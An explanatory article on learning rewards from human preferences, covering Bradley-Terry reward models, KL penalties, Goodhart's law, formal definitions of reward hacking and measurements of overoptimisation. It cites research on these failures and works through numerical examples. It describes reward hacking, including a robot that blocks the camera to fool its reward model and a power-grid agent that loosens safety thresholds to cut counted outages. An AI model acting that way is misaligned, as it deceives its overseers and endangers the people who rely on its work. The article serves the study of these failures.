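# When a reward learned from human preferences leaves out what shaped them

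## Learning a reward from human comparisons, and what it can miss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for tasks that are easy to judge but hard to specify. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to a customer's complaint, but most people can read two answers and pick the better one. Developers use the choices of these people, called *raters*, to train a *reward model*, which gives any output a numerical score. They then adjust the system so that its outputs score higher. The system being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Researchers first tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and it later became a standard step in turning a language model into an assistant.

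An output's *true utility* is how good it is for the people concerned. Training never measures this and instead maximises a *proxy reward*, which here is the reward model's score. The two can agree closely on ordinary outputs but diverge on the outputs that the policy ends up producing.

### From choices to a policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into an early assistant, InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. These raters wrote sample answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, which produced the starting policy. On about 33,000 prompts, the raters then ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst, which gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. OpenAI trained a reward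 model with 6 billion parameters to predict which output in each pair the raters preferred. No human took part in the last stage, in which the policy answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores. The raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time.

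Fitting a score to choices takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, under which the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

where r is the score. This is the same as a logistic function of the difference r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. Developers choose the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each output gets a single score, and the formula has no place for who was choosing.

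For the last stage, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective. The policy π should maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the prompt, y the output and π₀ the starting policy. The second term is the *KL penalty*. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which takes the outputs that the new policy produces and averages the logarithm of the ratio between their new and starting probabilities. It is zero if the policy has not moved. The penalty preserves some variety in the outputs, and it keeps the policy near the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate. Ouyang and colleagues say they added it to mitigate *overoptimisation*, meaning optimisation of the proxy reward past the point at which true utility starts to fall.

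This objective has an exact solution, which real training only approaches:

π(y given x) = π₀(y given x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each output's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x), the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are two possible outputs, equally likely at the start, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. With β = 1, the multipliers are about 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities become 73% and 27%. With β = 0.1, the multipliers are exp(10), about 22,000, and 1, so the better-scoring output's probability becomes 99.995%.

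The Bradley-Terry model also predicts that raters would choose an output with a lead of 1 about 73% of the time. So at β = 1 this toy policy produces the more popular output about as often as raters would choose it, while at β = 0.1 it produces that output almost every time. A smaller β also amplifies the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates an output by 0.5, the mistake multiplies that output's odds against a correctly scored rival by about 1.6 at β = 1, and by about 148 at β = 0.1.

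A cruder way to optimise, *best-of-n*, leaves the policy unchanged, draws n outputs and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Raising n has roughly the same effect as lowering β. Rafailov and colleagues' own method drops the separate reward model. They rearrange the solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy, then fit the policy directly to the raters' choices. Their method keeps the same objective and Bradley-Terry assumption, so it also leaves out anything missing from the comparisons.

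Many tasks no longer need raters. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training on mathematics and other checkable problems keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, which gives a positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. Learned rewards are still used for open-ended work such as chat, advice and writing. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) has both a stage of automatic checks and a human-feedback stage, which uses a reward model trained partly on human preferences. That model is *generative*, meaning that it writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before it scores them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) abandons single-score reward models. Instead, the policy itself grades hard-to-check outputs against written rubrics, and the paper reports that a minimal set of human annotations is enough. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026)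 uses a generative reward model but still trains it on preference pairs, with a loss much like the one for an ordinary scalar score.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This observation, *Goodhart's law*, is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

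The adage gives no reason for the collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- *Regressional*: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone (the example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019)).
- *Extremal*: hard selection reaches conditions unlike those in which proxy and goal went together, such as winds too strong for the gauge that measures them.
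- *Causal*: an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises test scores by altering them and nobody learns anything.
- *Adversarial*: other agents with goals of their own exploit the measure, as in the (possibly legendary) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

The regressional effect is unavoidable with an inexact proxy, but it can be mild. Suppose the proxy is true utility plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. An output that scores two units above average on the proxy is then, on average, one unit above average in true utility, so selection still helps, but by less than the score suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether harder selection keeps helping depends on the tail of the error's distribution,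 meaning how often very large errors occur. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Long tails make the strong form more likely.

The extremal mechanism is an obvious worry for reward models. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between outputs of policies that had only learned to imitate the raters' sample answers. A policy that is then trained hard to maximize the reward model's score can drift towards kinds of output that raters never compared. The KL penalty is meant to limit this drift.

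*Reward hacking* is the usual name for this sort of failure in reinforcement learning, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under one reward function and J₂(π) for what it earns under another. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

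J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, there is at least one switch of policy that the proxy counts as progress and the true reward counts as a loss.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. If the proxy rewards only a clean attic, it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, 1 to 0. The owner would score the same plans 1 to 2, so the proxy and the owner's reward are a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's ranking of any two such plans.

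The two-room proxy is unhackable only if the robot cannot randomise. Suppose the robot tosses a coin, cleans the attic on heads and does nothing on tails. The proxy assigns this policy 0.5 and assigns 0 to cleaning the kitchen for certain, but the owner values the coin toss at 0.5 and the clean kitchen at 1. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result for finite environments: over the set of all randomised policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them assigns every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. A language model is a randomised policy, so it would be surprising if a learned reward were unhackable.

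The theorem is less worrying than it first appears, because the definition requires only that a bad switch exist, and training might never come near it. The definition also counts harmless reversals. For example, a dish-washing robot that solved climate change would earn a low proxy reward and a high true one, which would make the pair hackable, but nobody expects training on dishes to produce such a robot. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Later writers often use the term "hacking" for the event itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says hacking occurs when optimisation actually shifts probability towards outputs that raise the proxy and degrade the true objective. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in a given system, and how badly.

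### What can be missing

A proxy reward can differ from true utility in any number of ways, but three gaps recur and they call for different repairs.

The reward may leave out an attribute that people care about. The attic-only proxy has no term for the kitchen, so neglecting the kitchen doesn't change the robot's reward. If cleaning the attic takes time or soap that the kitchen needed, the robot still earns more reward by using them in the attic. Adding the missing attribute to the reward fixes this, but someone has to notice it first.

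A rater's choice can depend on *hidden context*, which is anything that influences the choice but isn't given to the reward model, including the rater's identity and mood. InstructGPT's raters had not written most of the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that raters could misread what a user intended. OpenAI also asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when they compared answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same rater could reasonably choose differently between the same two answers under the two sets of instructions, yet the reward model receives only the prompt, the answers and the choice. The raters' identity seems to have had a modest effect in InstructGPT. Reward models predicted the choices of raters from their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters from a held-out group 69.6% of the time. But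 all these raters had passed the same screening test and worked from the same guidelines, so the comparison shows little about a wider public.

Or the rater may have been unable to see a relevant fact. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should have grasped an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the reward model. Recording everything about the raters, including their wishes, would not correct this reward, because the evidence they saw was wrong. This problem is called *partial observation*, and the fix is to give raters a better view of what the system did.

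More comparisons of the same kind do not close any of these gaps. For example, more judgements of the same camera image would only reinforce the reward model's wrong score.

### Too few ratings, or raters who differ

Some uncertainty about a score shrinks with more data and some does not, and the two kinds are easy to confuse. Suppose a café asks customers to score a coriander soup from one to five. Half love it and give it five. The other half find that coriander tastes of soap and give it one. After three scores, the owner's estimate of the average could easily be off by a whole point. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from having too little data. After 3,000 scores, she knows that the average is very close to three, but the scores are still all ones and fives. The remaining spread is *disagreement variance*. It comes from a fact about the customers that the score cards leave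 out, and she could account for it by asking each customer whether they like coriander.

Raters of text often disagree. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI experiment, found significant disagreement even between raters who understood the task in a similar way and were trying to be consistent. Neither agreement rates nor an ordinary reward model can separate differences in what raters want from slips of attention. The Bradley-Terry model scores output A about 1 point higher than output B whether every rater has a 73% chance of choosing A, or 73% of raters would always choose A and the rest would always choose B.

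## A recommender given two of its designer's four goals

A website that ranks posts or videos can easily count clicks, but it can't easily measure whether its community is better off. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled mathematically what happens when a designer rewards some goals and leaves out others. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces the idea to economics, where Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that agents distort their effort towards measurable tasks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask how much harm this does when the agent is a machine that keeps optimising.

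### The model

The model describes the world by a list of numbers called *attributes*, each of which measures something the designer values. True utility and a cost function both rise with every attribute. Only states whose cost stays within a limit are possible, so the attributes compete for a shared resource. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The designer gives the AI system a proxy reward that depends on only some of the attributes. The system then changes the world step by step until the proxy reward approaches its highest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the steps it takes.

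Their example is a recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality (meaningful interactions), content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. The squares of their values may total at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and page space. The designers reward ad revenue and engagement quality, but leave out diversity, which is costly to measure, and well-being, which is extremely hard to measure. The recommender starts from a chronological or random ranking, with plenty of diversity and well-being. As it optimises, true utility rises, levels off and then drops quickly. This eventually happens whichever two attributes the designers reward.

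A simplified example, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows why. In it, every floor is zero, the two rewarded attributes each equal a, and the other two each equal √(50 − a²), so the squares of all four always total 100.

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
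| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Between the first two rows, each rewarded attribute gains 2 and each unrewarded attribute loses 1.4, which is a good trade. Between the last two rows, each rewarded attribute gains 0.07 and each unrewarded attribute loses 1. The proxy reward increases in both cases.

### Why the omitted attributes fall to their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their Theorem 1 that if the optimisation settles in some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Suppose the recommender settled in a state with diversity above its minimum. Lowering diversity slightly would free some of the shared resource, which the recommender could use to increase ad revenue. The resulting state is possible, and it has a higher proxy reward because the proxy counts revenue and ignores diversity. So the original state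 was not the best one for the proxy, and the recommender would not have settled there. This holds even if the trade adds very little revenue and people care a lot about diversity.

Theorem 1 alone doesn't imply harm, since a floor might be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the harm has no limit. The condition is that, for any level of utility, the set of states that respect the resource limit and have at least that much utility is *compact*, ignoring the floors. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to that level or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If it doesn't hold, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy and one way of optimising it.

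The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. For example, suppose two attributes x and y must sum to at most 0, and utility is −exp(−x) − exp(−y). At x = y = 0, utility is −2. If the system is rewarded only for x, and y cannot fall below −5, it moves to x = 5 and y = −5. The x term improves from −1 to nearly 0, while the y term falls from −1 to about −148. With a floor of −10, the y term would fall to about −22,000. No increase in x can compensate, because the x term never rises above zero.

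Without diminishing returns the guarantee can fail, as an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) shows. Suppose x + y is at most 5, utility is x + 2y, and the proxy rewards only y. Each unit moved from x to y raises true utility by 1, so the proxy and true utility rise together regardless of the floor on x. If the proxy rewarded only x instead, each unit moved from y to x would lower true utility by 1. When utility and the constraint are linear, then, the effect of an omission depends on which attribute the designer left out, whereas under Theorem 2's condition any omission eventually lowers true utility if the floors are low enough.

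### Floors, and a better condition

The clause about low floors weakens Theorem 2 considerably. Neth points out that a system can satisfy the compactness condition and still leave people better off, because the omitted attributes reach their floors before much harm is done. This can happen with the illustrative recommender. If all four attributes start at 3, utility is 12 and much of the resource is unused. Optimising the proxy raises utility to 14.1, even though diversity and well-being fall to zero.

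Neth also argues that compactness is too strong a condition. It rules out any utility function with a lower limit, but optimising a proxy can do damage even when utility has such a limit. His replacement, *Actual Balance*, requires that some omitted attribute start above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum be worse than the starting state. Theorem 1 shows that, under this condition, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

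The recommender in the table meets Neth's condition. With diversity at zero, the other three attributes can total at most 17.3, which is below the starting utility of 18.8. The recommender that starts with 3 of everything fails the condition, because 17.3 is above its starting utility of 12. This seems a more useful test than compactness. It is easier for a designer to judge whether losing an unmeasured attribute entirely would be worse than the present state than to work out the shape of a set of states with no floors.

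### Two remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two repairs. For both, they also assume that utility is concave, meaning it has no increasing returns, and that the resource constraint is convex.

One repair is to define the objective over the full state of the world and require the system to keep every unrewarded attribute at its current level. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, as long as the proxy values the rewarded attributes correctly when the others stay at those levels. This can be very restrictive. In the first row of the table, the resource is fully used, so a recommender that may not change diversity or well-being can only trade revenue against engagement quality. Those two are already equal, so it can't improve anything. The system must also hold a presumably large set of unlisted attributes constant, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell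 concede is hard.

The other repair is to revise the proxy regularly. This fails if the system is wasteful enough, because it could destroy a great deal of diversity for a little revenue, and the designer would be safest switching it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* system, which reduces unrewarded attributes only as much as it needs to increase rewarded ones. The designer then rewards the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the extra utility gained by putting one more unit of the resource into an attribute. Near the current state, anything that raises this proxy also raises true utility. The designer must revise the proxy before the system moves too far from that state, so the system must change the world slowly enough for the designer to react, and it must not obstruct the revisions.

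In the recommender, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value, so the scarcest attributes are the most worth rewarding. At the start, sensitivity is about 0.17 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.08 for the other two, so the designers chose the right pair. At a = 5, all four sensitivities equal 0.1 and utility is at its maximum of 20. The designers should stop there, but they mistakenly keep the same proxy. More generally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two repairs leads to the best possible state. In each round, the designer rewards only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system holds all the others constant.

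Neth objects that the designer must be able to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He considers a more modest rule, stopping when things seem to be getting worse. The designer would then need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell. Between a = 5 and a = 6, the proxy reward rises by 20% while true utility falls by less than 3%, and in practice the harm might arrive late or have other causes.

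*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes evaluating a system on proxies it was not trained on. This would help here, because a designer who had reserved a diversity measure for evaluation would see diversity fall by a quarter over the same interval. Well-being would still go unchecked if nobody can measure it.

### What the model takes for granted

The theorems describe the result of *complete* optimisation and don't specify how quickly it is reached. In the illustration, utility stays above its starting level until a reaches 6.4, when the proxy reward is more than four-fifths of the way to its maximum. A recommender that stopped before then would have left its users better off, despite its incomplete reward. Training with a KL penalty also stops short of the maximum, so the theorems don't imply that a particular language model has passed its peak. Experiments have, however, measured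 a similar rise and fall.

The assumption of strict trade-offs matters just as much. In the model, a system can always cut one attribute and still keep another at its current level, but real attributes sometimes support each other. If users who see the same few topics every day get bored and leave, then cutting diversity also cuts ad revenue, and a recommender that maximises revenue would keep some diversity. The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't cover that case. The theorem fits best where goals compete for something scarce, such as space on a page or words in an answer.

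The model also assumes that only one person's utility matters and that the system reads attributes without error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave disagreement between people and limits on human rationality to later work. Their evidence is a proof and a worked example, with no data from a real recommender. It shows that omission alone is enough to cause serious harm, but not how often it does.

### All the goals, weighted wrongly

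Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that listing every attribute would not be enough. They study proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Such a proxy always leads to an efficient state, one in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse. But some efficient states are terrible, and they prove that, when the possible states are bounded, such a proxy can lead to the efficient state people like least. In their example, a restaurant's AI manager values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

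The same can happen to the illustrative recommender if its designers reward all four attributes but give ad revenue a weight of 100 and each of the others a weight of 1. The state that maximizes this proxy has revenue at almost 10 and the others at 0.1 each, for a true utility of about 10.3, which is worse than the 14.1 that came from leaving out two attributes.

Cross and colleagues also consider training that guarantees agreement with human values in nearly all states. An agent controlling two railway switches might value three of the four settings exactly as people do but give the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. If the agent optimises strongly, it will choose the crash. In a continuous world, a proxy with this flaw always exists, however small the permitted rate of disagreement, because the set of states that the agent overvalues can be arbitrarily small.

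These results show that such proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say plainly that they do not show such proxies to be likely. The spike in particular would be an unnatural result of training. In a plain-language account, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, the team adds that requiring the two sets of values to be close in every state would exclude the worst proxies, but that nobody could feasibly guarantee this.

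### How much information a safe reward needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are unsure whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid, since designers can usually patch a bad reward once they notice the problem. They argue that there are too many possible failures to patch in advance. They imagine a coding agent that runs a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them.

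They then prove a lower bound on the information about people's true preferences that a fixed, outcome-based reward must contain if a highly capable agent is to stay above a chosen safety threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) · KL(V ‖ v)

p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. V is the safety threshold, and v is roughly the true reward the agent would get by optimising an arbitrary objective. The KL term compares two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. A small p makes the bound large because the reward has to rank many alternatives correctly in case the best ones turn out to be unattainable.

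Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that there might be millions or billions of alternatives to list. The conclusion depends heavily on these guesses. With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits (290 kilobytes), which is no obstacle. For the bound to reach terabytes per outcome, v has to be astronomically small.

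The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other, but a reward model is useful only because it generalises. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the proof to outcomes grouped into clusters, with perfect generalisation within each cluster and none between them. They argue that the requirement could still be prohibitive.

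They are more optimistic about limited optimisation. They consider an agent that maximises λ times the proxy reward minus a KL penalty for departing from a harmless baseline. This is the RLHF objective with λ in place of 1/β. They prove under a mild condition that, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ do better than the baseline. The proof doesn't identify a safe λ for a given reward model, so developers have to find one by experiment.

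## Measuring overoptimisation against a simulated rater

A developer who wants to know how hard to optimise a reward has to track true utility during training, which requires many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided collecting them by using a second reward model in place of the human rater.

### The gold model and the two curves

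Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the *gold* model, treating its scores as true utility. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the output with the higher gold score as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded the gold score throughout. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero, so a negative score means that optimisation has made the policy worse.

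The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

The coefficient a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower it later. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. The second formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

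With a = 1 and b = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1 when d = 2, and returns to zero at d = 4. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, measured in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The peak at 4 nats corresponds to drawing about 147 outputs and keeping the best. The gain disappears at 16 nats, or about 24 million outputs. Drawing only 16 outputs already gives 90% of the maximum gain, so best-of-n is fairly safe at the sizes people normally use, if the coefficients are similar to these.

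Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. At four nats, best-of-n might have reached its peak while reinforcement learning has barely started to improve, so KL divergence can't serve as a common measure of optimisation. The two methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

The best-of-n formula passed a real test. Gao and colleagues settled on it after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They also varied the size of everything involved:

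- Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their errors did less damage.
- Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, whatever their size. Four passes through the same comparisons were no better than one, but four times as many comparisons helped substantially.
- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. One might have expected a more capable policy to exploit the proxy sooner. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, however.

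The reinforcement learning formula also gives a rough estimate of how much fresh data would help. If developers split training into k rounds and retrain the reward model on new comparisons before each round, the final gold score should increase by b·d·ln k. Gao and colleagues did not test this estimate, which assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up.

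### Why the gold score turns down

Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise would slow the rise of the gold score but never reverse it, so Gao and colleagues attribute the score's fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped helping.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes the problem with a simple decomposition:

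r = α·q + (1 − α)·s

Here q is the true quality of an output, s is a spurious feature that raters happened to reward, and α is the weight on quality. A smaller β amplifies s along with q.

A small example reproduces the rise and fall. Let α be 0.6, and let the starting policy choose with equal probability among a careful answer (q = 0.9, s = 0), a slick but thin answer (q = 0.4, s = 1) and a poor answer (q = 0.1, s = 0). Their rewards are 0.54, 0.64 and 0.06.

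| β | Careful | Slick | Poor | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 37% | 41% | 23% | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 37% | 60% | 3% | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 73% | 0.2% | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 99.995% | 0% | 0.40 |

Optimisation first removes the poor answer, which the reward model correctly scores as bad, and average quality improves. Only the careful and slick answers then remain, and the reward model ranks them in the wrong order, so further optimisation lowers average quality below where it began.

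Gans's argument is theoretical, with no measurements. He recommends a larger β where developers must build preferences into the policy. Otherwise he favours leaving the policy broad and selecting among its outputs afterwards, which makes it easier to change objectives. But selecting with the same flawed reward is best-of-n, which Gao and colleagues found also overoptimises.

### When a KL penalty protects

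Gao and colleagues trained most of their policies without a KL penalty. Adding one did not measurably improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping it by hand. This helps if training would otherwise run past the peak, but a developer without a gold model can't see where the peak is. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

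Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask when the penalty could guarantee a good result. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. As in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's proof, the answer depends on the error's tail. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. Financial returns are an example, while a normal distribution is *light-tailed*.

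Heavy-tailed error defeats the penalty as follows:

1. Pick a high threshold t, and let p be the starting policy's chance of producing an output whose proxy reward exceeds t.
2. Change the policy so that it produces such outputs with probability c/t, where c is a fixed number, and otherwise behaves as before.
3. Each of these outputs earns more than t, so the average proxy reward rises by roughly c or more.
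4. The change costs at most about (c/t)·ln(1/p) in KL divergence.
5. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as t increases. With a light tail it doesn't.
6. A policy with almost no KL divergence is almost the same as the starting policy. If true utility is itself light-tailed, its average can hardly have changed.

The table shows this calculation for c = 10, using p = 1/t³ for the heavy tail and p = exp(−t) for the light one.

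| Threshold t | Share of extreme outputs | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, a policy with heavy-tailed error gains 10 units of proxy reward by producing one extreme output in every 100,000. For any β the developer chooses, a high enough threshold makes the penalty negligible. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though it means only that the policy ends up no better than before training.

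If the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, the penalty works very well. The multiplier exp(r/β) splits into one factor for utility and another for error, and the error factor doesn't affect the policy's distribution of utility. As β shrinks, true utility rises without limit if it has no upper bound.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used the larger to score 16,000 outputs from a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one of the tests on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extremely high scores. A policy that produced the best of these inputs 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from the starting policy and gain only about 0.02 in reward. This suggests light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, since no search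 can cover every possible text.

If the reward model's errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured would not occur. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails. The slick answer above, for example, has a large error because it is mediocre. Selection can fail even if errors average zero at every level of quality. If only outputs of middling quality have variable errors, hard selection picks the middling outputs whose errors most inflate their scores and passes over excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues also allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors even though the open ones did not.

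A reward with an upper limit prevents the heavy-tailed failure but can introduce other errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### A penalty that grows faster for rare outputs

The KL penalty is weak against freak outputs because it depends on the logarithm of how much likelier they have become. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead, which is the average ratio of new to old probability, minus one, without taking a logarithm. An output that has become a million times likelier counts as 13.8 in the KL average and about a million in the χ² average. For the heavy-tailed policies in the last table, χ² rises from about 10,000 in the first row to 100 million in the last, while KL falls almost to zero.

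Their case for χ² starts from a new definition of reward hacking. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and they say that hacking occurs if optimising it leaves true reward lower than it was at the start. Unlike the definition by Skalse and colleagues, this one ignores reversals that leave people better off. Laidlaw and colleagues then prove that

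true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

where ρ is the correlation and each gain is in standard deviations of the starting policy's rewards. In the example of the three answers, ρ is about 0.68. At β = 0.2, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.24, and the actual gain is 0.32. At β = 0.01, it allows a loss of up to 0.22, and the actual loss is 0.20. A developer could use the bound as a warning, since estimating ρ takes human judgements of the starting policy's outputs only.

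In their chat experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward, following Gao and colleagues. The starting policy scored 16.37. Optimisation without a penalty reduced the score to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. The difference of 0.13 between the penalties is smaller than the standard deviation between runs with the KL penalty (0.27). Choosing the best strength for each penalty also required knowing the true reward, which a developer couldn't observe.

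The results were clearer in a simulation of insulin dosing, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A KL penalty on individual doses did not improve on the starting policy. Slightly smaller doses each look harmless, but together they pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. A χ² penalty on the whole distribution of doses and glucose levels raised true reward from −72,600 to −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. A chatbot giving a single answer has no such sequence of states, so the distinction between the two kinds of penalty disappears, but it could matter for agents that take many steps.

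*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards *flat* solutions, where small changes to the policy make little difference to the reward. It argues that reward models are more accurate there. In its experiments, this did better than a KL penalty, with a GPT model judging the chat outputs.

### Measurements since 2022

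Human evaluators have seen the same rise and fall. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), they judged that a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had improved after 79 steps but had become much worse by step 158, while its proxy reward kept rising. A few checkpoints aren't enough to confirm a formula for this pattern.

Dropping the separate reward model doesn't prevent the decline either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that fit the policy directly to preferences, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data don't establish the logarithmic form.

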